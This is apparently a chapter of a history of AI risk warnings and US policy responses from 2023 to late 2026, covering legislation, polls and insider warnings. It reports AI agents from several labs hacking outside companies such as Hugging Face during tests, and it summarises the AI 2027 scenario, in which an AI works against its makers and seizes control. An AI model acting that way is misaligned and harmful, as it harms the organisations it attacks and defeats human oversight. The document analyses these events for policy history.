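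This success was limited, though some campaigners have since worried that it came too soon. No government ordered the pause that the Future of Life Institute had asked for, and no leading lab accepted it. Altman told senators in May that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so for six months, which committed him to very little. Musk, the pause letter's most famous signatory, announced a new AI company in July.

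## AI warnings in a less receptive period, 2024–2025

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 agreed that AI might cause catastrophic harm, and planned further summits. At the third, in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. By then California's governor had vetoed an AI safety bill and Donald Trump had cancelled President Biden's executive order on AI.

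Officials became less willing to act on public concern about AI, though the concern was about as common as before. When the Pew Research Center repeated its question about AI in daily life, 51 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited in 2024 and 50 percent in 2025, compared with 52 percent in August 2023.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047 |
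| 20 January 2025 | Trump repeals Biden's executive order, and the Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 11 February | Vance speaks in Paris |
| 3 April | The scenario *AI 2027* appears |
| 1 July | The US Senate votes 99–1 to drop a ban on state AI laws |
| 7 August | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| 13 September | California's legislature passes SB 53 |
| 16 September | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes on sale |
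| 29 September | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 22 October | The Future of Life Institute publishes a call to prohibit superintelligence |

### A veto from someone who accepted the warning

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Their developers would have had to write plans for preventing catastrophes and be able to shut the models down. They would also have faced a form of liability for "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, and OpenAI opposed it. The state assembly passed it 41 to 9, but the Chamber of Commerce and other groups urged Governor Gavin Newsom to stop it (Engadget, *California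 Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*).

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before protecting the public, and thought California might need its own rules if Congress did nothing. He objected to how the bill chose its targets. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones, he wrote, while the bill would impose strict standards on a large model's most basic functions. Wiener replied that the message criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough (reported in TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*).

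Industry pressure may explain the veto better than Newsom's stated reasons do, but in his veto message he publicly accepted the argument for acting early while rejecting the bill. He also asked a group of academics, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help the state develop "workable guardrails". In the press release *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) claimed that they had brought AI safety to the forefront of a national movement. They had an obvious reason to claim this, but they also kept their promise to continue working on legislation.

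### DeepSeek and the Paris summit

Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal Biden's order, and he did so within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, so it can't have caused the repeal, but it did affect the argument that followed.

R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many tests, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek put the cost of the underlying model's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and chip purchases. A week after R1's release, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry.

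ChatGPT had made many people worry about AI, but DeepSeek's R1 made officials worry about China having it, which is an argument for developing AI faster. Many Americans had drawn a similar conclusion from Hiroshima. R1 also supported Newsom's objection that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. It came out four months after his veto, and by DeepSeek's figures it fell far below the bill's thresholds.

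Three weeks after the release, Vance told the Paris summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) reported that he warned against crippling a growing industry. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised him for rejecting precaution in favour of "permissionless innovation". The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, and within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

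Bengio's international report on AI safety, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley, came out on 29 January 2025 so that delegates could discuss it at the Paris summit. Kingdon's advice to have material ready for a predictable date was sound, but when the summit was planned in 2023, nobody could be sure that the people attending in 2025 would still want to hear it.

### *AI 2027*

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describes, almost month by month, how a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research. China steals one of its models, which tightens the race between the two countries. Signs then appear that OpenBrain's newest AI is working against its makers, and a committee has to decide whether to slow down. In the ending where it decides not to, AI systems gradually take control of the economy and kill almost everyone in 2030. The main authors were Daniel Kokotajlo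 (formerly of OpenAI), Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. Romeo Dean worked part-time on forecasts of computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging, as he describes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the day after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, which was poor timing for front-page coverage. Its authors had worked on the scenario for over a year, finishing a draft in December 2024 and revising it over the following months. Nothing in their accounts suggests that they chose April for political reasons.

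The year in the title caused more trouble than the publication date. Many readers took it as a firm prediction, and Lifland thinks the title contributed to that. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, he explains that 2027 was about Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, meaning Kokotajlo thought the relevant breakthrough was as likely to come before then as after. By publication Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, but changing the year would have meant rewriting much of the story, and all the authors still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

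*AI 2027* was meant for a wide audience. Lifland says that a story makes the danger feel more real than an abstract argument does, and that people are more likely to finish it. A few weeks after publication, the project's blog post *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* reported almost a million visitors to the website, which Lifland put at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. A year later, when Rodriguez and Cox introduced the project's next scenario, they said that millions had read the first.

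Bengio recommended *AI 2027*, and some readers who disagreed with its forecast still thought it worth reading. Others criticized the model behind the forecast, and the authors accepted some of the corrections. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction. After Kokotajlo pushed his forecast back in 2025, Marcus reported in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry at having been misled. The change was smaller than this suggests, since Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to about 2030. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had found the scenario far-fetched, reports that he and Lifland moved their dates earlier again in the first months of 2026. But an official who had felt pressed by a specific year now had a reason to discount the same people's next warning. Sagan's critics had used his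 Kuwait forecast in much the same way.

### What Vance said

Vance is the most senior official known to have read the scenario. On 15 May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat published a conversation with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Days later Douthat interviewed Vance in Rome and asked how much he worried about AI. According to Metacast's machine transcript, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, Vance said that truck drivers would probably keep their jobs, but that he feared for teenagers who preferred chatbots to people and worried that cybersecurity might soon cease to exist. "I'm worried about this stuff," he said, adding that he had read the paper by Douthat's earlier guest.

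Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He feared that if the United States paused and China didn't, Americans might end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI".

A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, took this as proof that readers had received the scenario as a warning about competition with China, and that it had failed with the officials who mattered. A commenter replied that people in Washington had talked about beating China for a decade, and that getting a vice president even to consider a pause was an achievement for one piece of writing. The commenter is more convincing about where the China argument came from, since R1 alone would have put it in Vance's mind by May. But the scenario's plot, in which a theft leaves China only a few months behind, did nothing to weaken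 that argument.

How far the scenario changed Vance's views is unclear, because nobody asked him the same question before he read it. The Paris speech is a poor baseline, since politicians lecture foreign governments in a different tone than they use with a friendly columnist. His later language doesn't help much either. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reported that by September 2026 he was speaking of some AI companies in almost demonic terms. Although this sounds very different from the Paris speech, he had already in Rome called AI's effect on lonely young people potentially "dark", a concern that didn't depend on *AI 2027*.

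The scenario also gave him nothing to decide. It stated that it was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its goal was predictive accuracy. The team that wrote it was only considering policy recommendations that spring, and published a plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040 in July 2026 (Axios' *First look* (2026)), fifteen months after the scenario.

### GPT-5 and the book

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. Sam Altman compared using it to talking to an expert with a doctorate. Users quickly posted its mistakes, and many were upset that OpenAI had withdrawn an older model they liked. The company restored that model for paying customers within days. Commentators asked whether AI progress was stalling. David Sacks, Trump's main adviser on AI, wrote the weekend after the release that predictions of a rapid take-off had been wrong.

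METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, found GPT-5 roughly in line with the existing trend of improvement. The model disappointed people because they judged it against Altman's promises and their memories of GPT-4.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out less than six weeks later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had called for a worldwide shutdown in 2023, wrote it with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, because developers cannot choose the goals these systems acquire in training. They call for an international ban, with monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the most advanced AI chips.

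By early 2024, MIRI had decided to prioritize public communication and policy over technical research, partly because it was encouraged by the response to the warnings of 2023. The book's exact publication date depended on the publisher's schedule. Soares announced the book in May and asked supporters to order early, since advance orders count towards the first-week sales used for bestseller lists. When GPT-5 came out in August, it was too late to move the date. The disappointing release made the book's warning seem less urgent, although it did not refute the book, which does not predict when superintelligence will arrive.

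*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) was written for general readers and, through them, politicians. It carried endorsements from people respected in Washington, including Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre. The book reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. The newspaper's reviewer compared it to a Scientology manual, while the *Guardian*'s found it clear and took its argument seriously. The book brought the subject to television and bookshops, but it is hard to trace any official decision in 2025 to it.

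### The call for a ban

The Future of Life Institute's new statement was one sentence long, like the 2023 extinction statement, but it included a demand for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". According to the preamble, the statement was needed now because leading companies had openly made superintelligence their goal for the coming decade. Meta had named a division after it in June.

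The organisers chose a different audience than in 2023. Hinton and Bengio signed again, this time alongside Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, former Obama and Biden adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said earlier disputes had mostly been between specialists, but criticism had now become mainstream. As with the pause letter, no head of a leading lab signed. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year.

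The institute released a poll with the statement. Of 2,000 American adults, 64 percent thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or should never build it. Only 5 percent favoured the existing approach of fast, lightly regulated development. An advocacy group commissioned these questions, and they did not measure how important the issue was to respondents.

The White House did not take up the ban. In December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

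### What legislators did

That order followed a defeat in Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tried to save the provision by tying it to broadband money and then shortening it to five years. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Senators agreed less than the 99–1 vote against the provision suggests, because they tend to join the winning side once a provision is doomed. The opposition came from forty state attorneys general, seventeen Republican governors, children's safety groups and the music industry, who talked about child abuse, AI imitations of singers and states' rights. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the House bill without noticing the provision, came closer to the longer-term worry about AI when she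 objected that nobody knew what it would be able to do in ten years. AI safety groups had also lobbied against the ban, but they were a small part of a coalition that would have existed without them.

SB 53 has a much clearer connection to earlier warnings. Wiener wrote it after Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047. Some of the same organisations sponsored both bills, and SB 53 drew on a report by experts Newsom had convened when he issued the veto. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and liability for harm. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

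The release of *If Anyone Builds It* and the superintelligence statement can't explain why the legislature passed SB 53, because it passed the bill three days before the book went on sale and more than a month before the statement. The experts' draft report, published in March, also came before *AI 2027*. The governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but its sponsor and coalition remained, and he had committed himself in writing to doing something.

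### Did the warnings fail, or prepare the ground?

The three publications of 2025 have no such record yet. Their supporters can argue that the publications were softening up the public for a later policy window, in Kingdon's sense, but supporters of any failed warning could argue the same.

A warning that made later action more likely should leave evidence. Later bills might borrow its wording or definitions, as SB 53 did from the work that followed SB 1047. Officials who had read it might respond to the next alarming event sooner than similar officials who hadn't, or choose its proposal over another that was already available. If both groups responded alike, the event would be a better explanation than the warning. Office diaries, drafts and private messages from before the event would be stronger evidence than officials' later recollections.

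Polls can test part of this. Pew's flat figures show no rise in general concern in 2024 and 2025, although a question about daily life could miss a growing belief that AI might kill everyone. People may also come to believe this without naming AI as a top problem. In its post on reactions to the scenario, the AI Futures Project stood by a prediction that only 4 percent of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in 2027, even with AI systems able to hack on their own by then. Climate change had scored 1 percent in the same Gallup poll the month before. If that forecast is right, a low figure would not show that the warnings had failed, and anyone using this measure as a test would have to say beforehand what number would count.

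Recruitment may be easier to measure. Lifland told AXRP that people were entering AI safety work because of *AI 2027*, and that they understood the danger more clearly than they might have otherwise. He was disappointed by how little good work others had built on it. His account of recruitment is an impression rather than a count, but organisations could check it by asking applicants what first worried them, preferably before another incident changes their answers.

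## AI warnings and public opinion, April to September 2026

People who warned about AI in 2025 had forecasts and arguments, but no example of an AI system attacking a company on its own. They got one in July 2026, when OpenAI announced that its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had broken into another company's computers during a test. Seven weeks later, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that spread further than earlier ones. By the end of September, most Americans were telling pollsters that AI might threaten humanity. The polls only partly support the explanation that the attack frightened people and that this fear made them receptive to Coxon's warning.

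### The Hugging Face attack

An earlier alarm came in April, when Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. ChatGPT had made people anxious after they tried it themselves, but most people had to rely on Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview and could suspect that the company was advertising.

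The July incident was harder to dismiss because it had a victim, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. The company disclosed an intrusion into its systems in mid-July, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosures that followed. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and said on 30 July that its systems had hacked three organisations. On 5 August Meta blamed a misconfigured test for a break-in by its Muse model. On 18 September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, Google said that Gemini had got into three companies the previous May.

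The attack on Hugging Face fits most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden and unusual, and legislators learned that an AI was responsible at about the same time as everyone else. But the damage was hard to picture, and few people outside the industry had heard of the company. Later disclosures partly made up for this by putting the subject back in the news, much as the drought and the Toronto conference had done for global warming in 1988. In late August METR reported that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test had joined the attack, and newspapers covered the story again.

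On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, AI company employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The warning that reached people who don't follow technology came six weeks later, from one man. This suggests that a recent event is not enough to get a warning widely heard, since the letter was prompt and came from insiders.

### Coxon's post

On 8 September, Coxon wrote on X that the people developing AI sincerely believed "it could kill us all" by 2030. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives". He began a round of media interviews the same day.

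In a *Fortune* commentary, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) counted more than 150 million views two days later. She thought this might be the first AI warning to reach the mainstream. The country singer Sheryl Crow had told her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously, and a friend who covered arts and culture had asked Forlini what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse".

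This was not the first, since Hinton's interviews and the extinction statement were international news in 2023. The view count is also a poor measure of how many people took the warning in, because X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, whether or not they read it. A Reuters/Ipsos poll gives a better idea of how far the wider story spread. In mid-September, 69 percent of Americans said they had followed the news of major AI companies calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. That news included much more than Coxon's post, but the poll suggests that the subject had reached well beyond people who read about technology.

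### Why it spread

Forlini and her editor thought that the Hugging Face attack had prepared the audience by giving people a tangible example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. This is plausible, and Coxon's claim would probably have sounded stranger in June. But "Pacing the Frontier" had the same advantage, so the attack can't be the whole explanation.

Forlini also suggested that worries about jobs and data centres had made the public more receptive. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that in March 2026, 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56 percent eleven months earlier. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share expecting fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in August 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026. Data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections due on 3 November, partly because their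 noise angered neighbours. These worries can help explain why people were ready to think badly of AI companies, but they had been building for months, so they don't explain why people noticed this particular post.

Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, shortly before the company was due to go public. This protected him from the charge that he was profiting from what he condemned, much as leaving Google had helped Hinton's credibility in 2023.

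Coxon's most unusual advantage was that a senior colleague still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, whom Forlini describes as the company's head of alignment, reposted the warning. Free Press Journal's *AI Safety Fears Grow As US Lawmakers Push New Rules* quotes him as writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and putting the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. His estimate covers a longer period than Coxon's warning, so it doesn't confirm the date, but it does support the claim that people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Readers might otherwise have attributed that belief to one unhappy employee. In the same week, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's head of research, published his own concerns about what AI could do to humanity.

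### Leike, "Right to Warn" and Coxon

Insiders had resigned and warned the public before. Jan Leike, who led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling future superintelligent systems, left in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Leike was more senior than Coxon and more specific, but a reader could mistake his complaint for a dispute over one company's priorities. He joined Anthropic within weeks, which implied that the solution was to work for a more careful company, whereas Coxon had worked at both companies and condemned both.

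In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The letter mentioned human extinction near the beginning but was mostly about the right to criticise an employer. The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, set up anonymous channels for reporting dangers, allow open criticism and not retaliate against employees who went public. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including every signatory who still worked at OpenAI.

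"Right to Warn" proposed whistleblower protections that legislators could use. California's SB 53 included similar protections a year later, although its sponsors had other reasons to want them and the letter's influence is hard to isolate. Coxon's post offered legislators no comparable proposal but received far more attention. People outside the industry can repeat "it could kill us all" more easily than a request for better reporting channels.

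The comparison also casts doubt on the shares as an explanation for the size of Coxon's audience. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed "Right to Warn" and later led the work on *AI 2027*, had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement when he left, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. His sacrifice impressed people who followed AI safety, but his warning reached a far smaller audience than Coxon's. Giving up money probably makes a warning more credible to those who hear it without adding many listeners.

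Coxon had several advantages besides the date. His message was blunter, he spoke about the industry as a whole, and a named colleague backed him within the same news cycle. Other former insiders spoke out at about the same time. Josh Engels, who had worked on safety at Google DeepMind, said there were "no adults in the room", and Joe Benton, who had led a safety team at Anthropic, said AI could advance too fast for people to prepare unless they worried about it now. Both had relevant experience, but neither became the main figure in the coverage. Studying only the warning that succeeded can make its date seem more important than it was, as with Hansen's testimony in 1988.

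### No evidence and no proposal

The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". She wanted him to name specific instances of negligence that somebody could correct, and feared that general alarm would produce "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not really a whistleblower, because he had revealed no private information about either company. Forlini agreed with much of this, and thought the post was more likely to create anxiety than change because Coxon had named no project to shut down, no executive who should resign and no law to pass.

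Her partial reply was that vagueness could be useful, because other researchers might feel able to speak if Coxon could do so without documents. She also thought the subject was serious enough that the public needed to hear from credible insiders, even when they left things out.

A better reply separates Coxon's two claims. He said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone, and the public statements of people like Hubinger are good evidence of that, without any leaked email. He also said that OpenAI and Anthropic were acting irresponsibly, and the critics were right to ask for details of that charge. The companies' own reports of break-ins gave it some support, but they didn't show that executives had ignored warnings.

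The complaint about proposals is fair if Coxon was addressing the public, as his interviews suggest. His explicit request was to other AI researchers, whom he urged to consider whether to "take this moment to call for different conditions". Researchers can do that, but the arts reporter who wrote to Forlini had no similar request to act on. Hansen's 1988 warning also lacked a request that the public could act on.

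Proposals followed four days later, on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and for international cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. It is unclear whether Coxon's post prompted the essay. The July letter had nearly the same title, and Altman had already indicated that OpenAI might slow some of its work.

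After Anthropic's shares began trading in November, Amodei followed the essay by announcing a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's latest model, according to KTVU. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at certain tasks about twice as fast as in 2025, so a six-week delay gives up only a little of that speed. The delay was small, but no leading lab had agreed to any delay when the Future of Life Institute asked for six months in 2023.

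### What Americans told pollsters in September

Several polls came out within three weeks of Coxon's post. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Public First poll for Politico. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes one by CBS and YouGov, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared at the end of the month.

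| Poll | Dates in September | US adults | Subject of question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 | 2,064 | Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
| CBS News | 16–18 | 2,051 | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most worried; most would slow development but not stop it |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 | 1,277 | Slowing AI development | 55% a good thing, 13% a bad thing |
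| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 | National sample | Whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

Headlines about the Politico poll reported that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk. The three answers from "moderate" to "almost certain" add up to 63 percent, the figure in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). But "moderate" was the most popular of the three, and respondents could interpret it in very different ways. The 17 percent who chose "almost certain" are also hard to interpret, because their answer implies a far higher risk than Hubinger's stated minimum of 10 percent. Some of them surely meant it, but others may have chosen the strongest answer to express their dislike of AI.

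Answers about policy depended heavily on the options each poll offered. When Politico offered a choice between pausing and continuing development, 48 percent chose the pause and 31 percent chose to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent preferred to slow down. CBS News found similar results. Many people who choose a pause when the only alternative is to continue would probably accept something milder.

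Quinnipiac also asked people whether they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous agents doing it. Even after a summer of stories about rogue agents, 52 percent said humans and 33 percent said agents. The Hugging Face attack may have made loss of control easier to imagine, but more people still feared human misuse.

People outside the United States had similar worries. Public First asked Politico's questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain on the same days. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian-language report, says between 55 and 65 percent of people in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk. An average of 12 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, lower than the American figure.

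### Did concern rise after the incidents?

A high figure in September might have been just as high in June, so only polls that repeated an earlier question can show whether opinion changed. Those polls show less change than the September headlines suggest.

Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, about three weeks before OpenAI's announcement. Fifty-two percent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the same share as in August 2023, although worry about its effect on jobs had grown.

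Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53 percent expected more harm, which the pollsters called little changed. This is the most direct before-and-after comparison available, and it shows almost no effect. But the question was about everyday life, and someone could have decided between the two polls that AI might end humanity without changing their answer.

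The share of Reuters/Ipsos respondents who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, the highest since the poll began asking in March. With about 1,300 respondents, a three-point difference could easily be chance. If the rise was real, its timing fits Coxon's post and Amodei's essay better than the Hugging Face attack, which happened before both polls.

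Only the polling firm YouGov has asked about extinction in the same words over several years. In its *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), 46 percent of 20,810 adults polled that April were very or somewhat concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The figure fell to 43 percent in November 2023 and, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, to 36 percent by the end of 2024. The question is ambiguous because people can be very concerned about an outcome they consider unlikely, but it was equally ambiguous in each poll.

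The increase since then is largely political. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, while it went from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives. An incident that only frightened people should have affected both groups. The gap suggests that many Americans were also responding to politics, perhaps to President Trump, who dismissed the warnings and whom liberals were already inclined to disbelieve. The comparison includes no data between 2023 and September 2026, so liberal concern may have started to rise long before July.

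Some of the concern about AI probably rose late in the period. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* reported that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a survey of 18–21 September. But worry about jobs began to grow well before the incidents, and answers to the questions that pollsters repeated over the summer shifted by a few points at most. The attack and the warnings got a great deal of attention from a public that was already uneasy, but there is no good evidence that they changed many minds about AI in general.

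The growing party gap could become a problem for people who warn about extinction. In 2023 they could tell legislators that liberals and conservatives were about equally worried. If concern about extinction becomes a way to show party loyalty, AI incidents could meet the same difficulty as the Three Mile Island accident.

None of these figures measures how much weight voters give AI. Before the summer's incidents, The Argument, an American magazine that runs its own polls, discussed what might make voters give it more. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who works on the polls, said, "What I worry about is the answer to that question is a crisis."

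The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), published in early October, suggests how extinction fits among people's other worries. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, put the possible loss of his job first. He also mentioned the killer robots in *The Terminator*, but said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Viewers of *The Day After* felt similarly powerless about nuclear war in 1983.

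## AI warnings and the US government, September to December 2026

Jacob Coxon posted his warning on 8 September 2026, eight weeks before the American congressional elections. During those weeks, politicians in both parties called for AI companies to slow down, and most Americans told pollsters that slowing down would be good. Congress still passed no law on the subject, partly because of the calendar. President Trump's opposition was a bigger obstacle, and supporters of a law disagreed about what it should contain.

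### Eight weeks before an election

Congress's window to act before the elections was "essentially shut" by 16 September, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). That day John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, planned to ask for unanimous consent to his bill, a shortcut that works only if no senator objects. The bill would require a "kill switch" for AI, controlled by companies rather than the government. Kennedy thought nothing broader could pass before the elections, and probably not in the "lame-duck" weeks between the elections and when the new Congress arrived in January. After the elections, The National Law Review still listed an AI Kill Switch Act among the bills that needed votes.

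Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said on 13 September that he would recall the House to vote on AI regulation "if we had the solution" (quoted in Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*). He wanted a summit of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the big labs first. Johnson was defending inaction, but there was indeed no agreed solution, which Kingdon counted among the reasons policy windows close.

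But the calendar can't be the whole explanation. Basu expected the stalemate to last until early 2029 whichever party won Congress, because Trump could veto bills until then.

### Trump's opposition and the Democrats' divisions

Trump dismissed the September warnings as the work of "a lot of negative forces" and said that whoever won AI would win everything that mattered. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, argued more carefully that if OpenAI and Anthropic thought AI was moving too fast, they could slow themselves down without asking Washington to restrain their competitors. Some of Trump's allies in venture capital suspected that the leading labs wanted rules that would protect their position, as critics of the extinction statement had in 2023.

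Sacks had a fair point about companies that describe a mortal danger and keep building. But a lab that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and the danger may be just as great if they continue. Only a rule that applied to everyone would solve that problem.

Democrats felt more urgency but had no common plan. Barack Obama was privately urging them to make AI a top priority, and Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, called a meeting to discuss what to do. Some wanted to ban superintelligence, and others wanted a new committee or federal safety reviews. *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) found little agreement among lawmakers by 25 September.

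Some Republicans disagreed with Trump. Senator Josh Hawley was investigating the existential risk from AI. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working with Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a plan for companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Dario Amodei's September essay had convinced him that AI development must slow down. So the warnings had reached some of the people whose support a bill would need, but none of them could stop Trump from vetoing it.

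### The United Nations and the White House accord

The labs also tried another audience, the UN Security Council. Amodei and Sam Altman briefed it on the risks of AI on 23 September, the same day that Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill to ban superintelligence (Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The council includes China, whose cooperation any worldwide limit would need. But the United States can veto the council's resolutions, so a binding decision would have depended on Trump too.

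The White House announced an AI incident hotline with China that month, during a state visit by Xi Jinping. Governments prepare such visits long in advance, so the briefing two days earlier probably had little influence on the announcement.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. The accord was voluntary and no court could enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

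The accord was close to what Sacks had recommended, since the companies would restrain themselves and Congress would not need to act. It let Trump respond to public worry five weeks before the elections without signing a law. The accord may have relieved some pressure on Congress, although a law was already unlikely that autumn.

The companies didn't assume this arrangement would last. Three days after the signing, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress.

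### What the elections changed

In the midterm elections on 3 November, Democrats won 260 House seats and Republicans 173, according to results as of 4 December in *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years* (Commander, 2026). The total was not yet fully certified, as Minnesota was due to certify a recount on 8 December in a race the Democrat had won by 317 votes. Two Louisiana seats were going to runoffs on 12 December, and Republicans were favoured in both, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. In the Senate, Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats, counting Sanders and another independent who sit with them.

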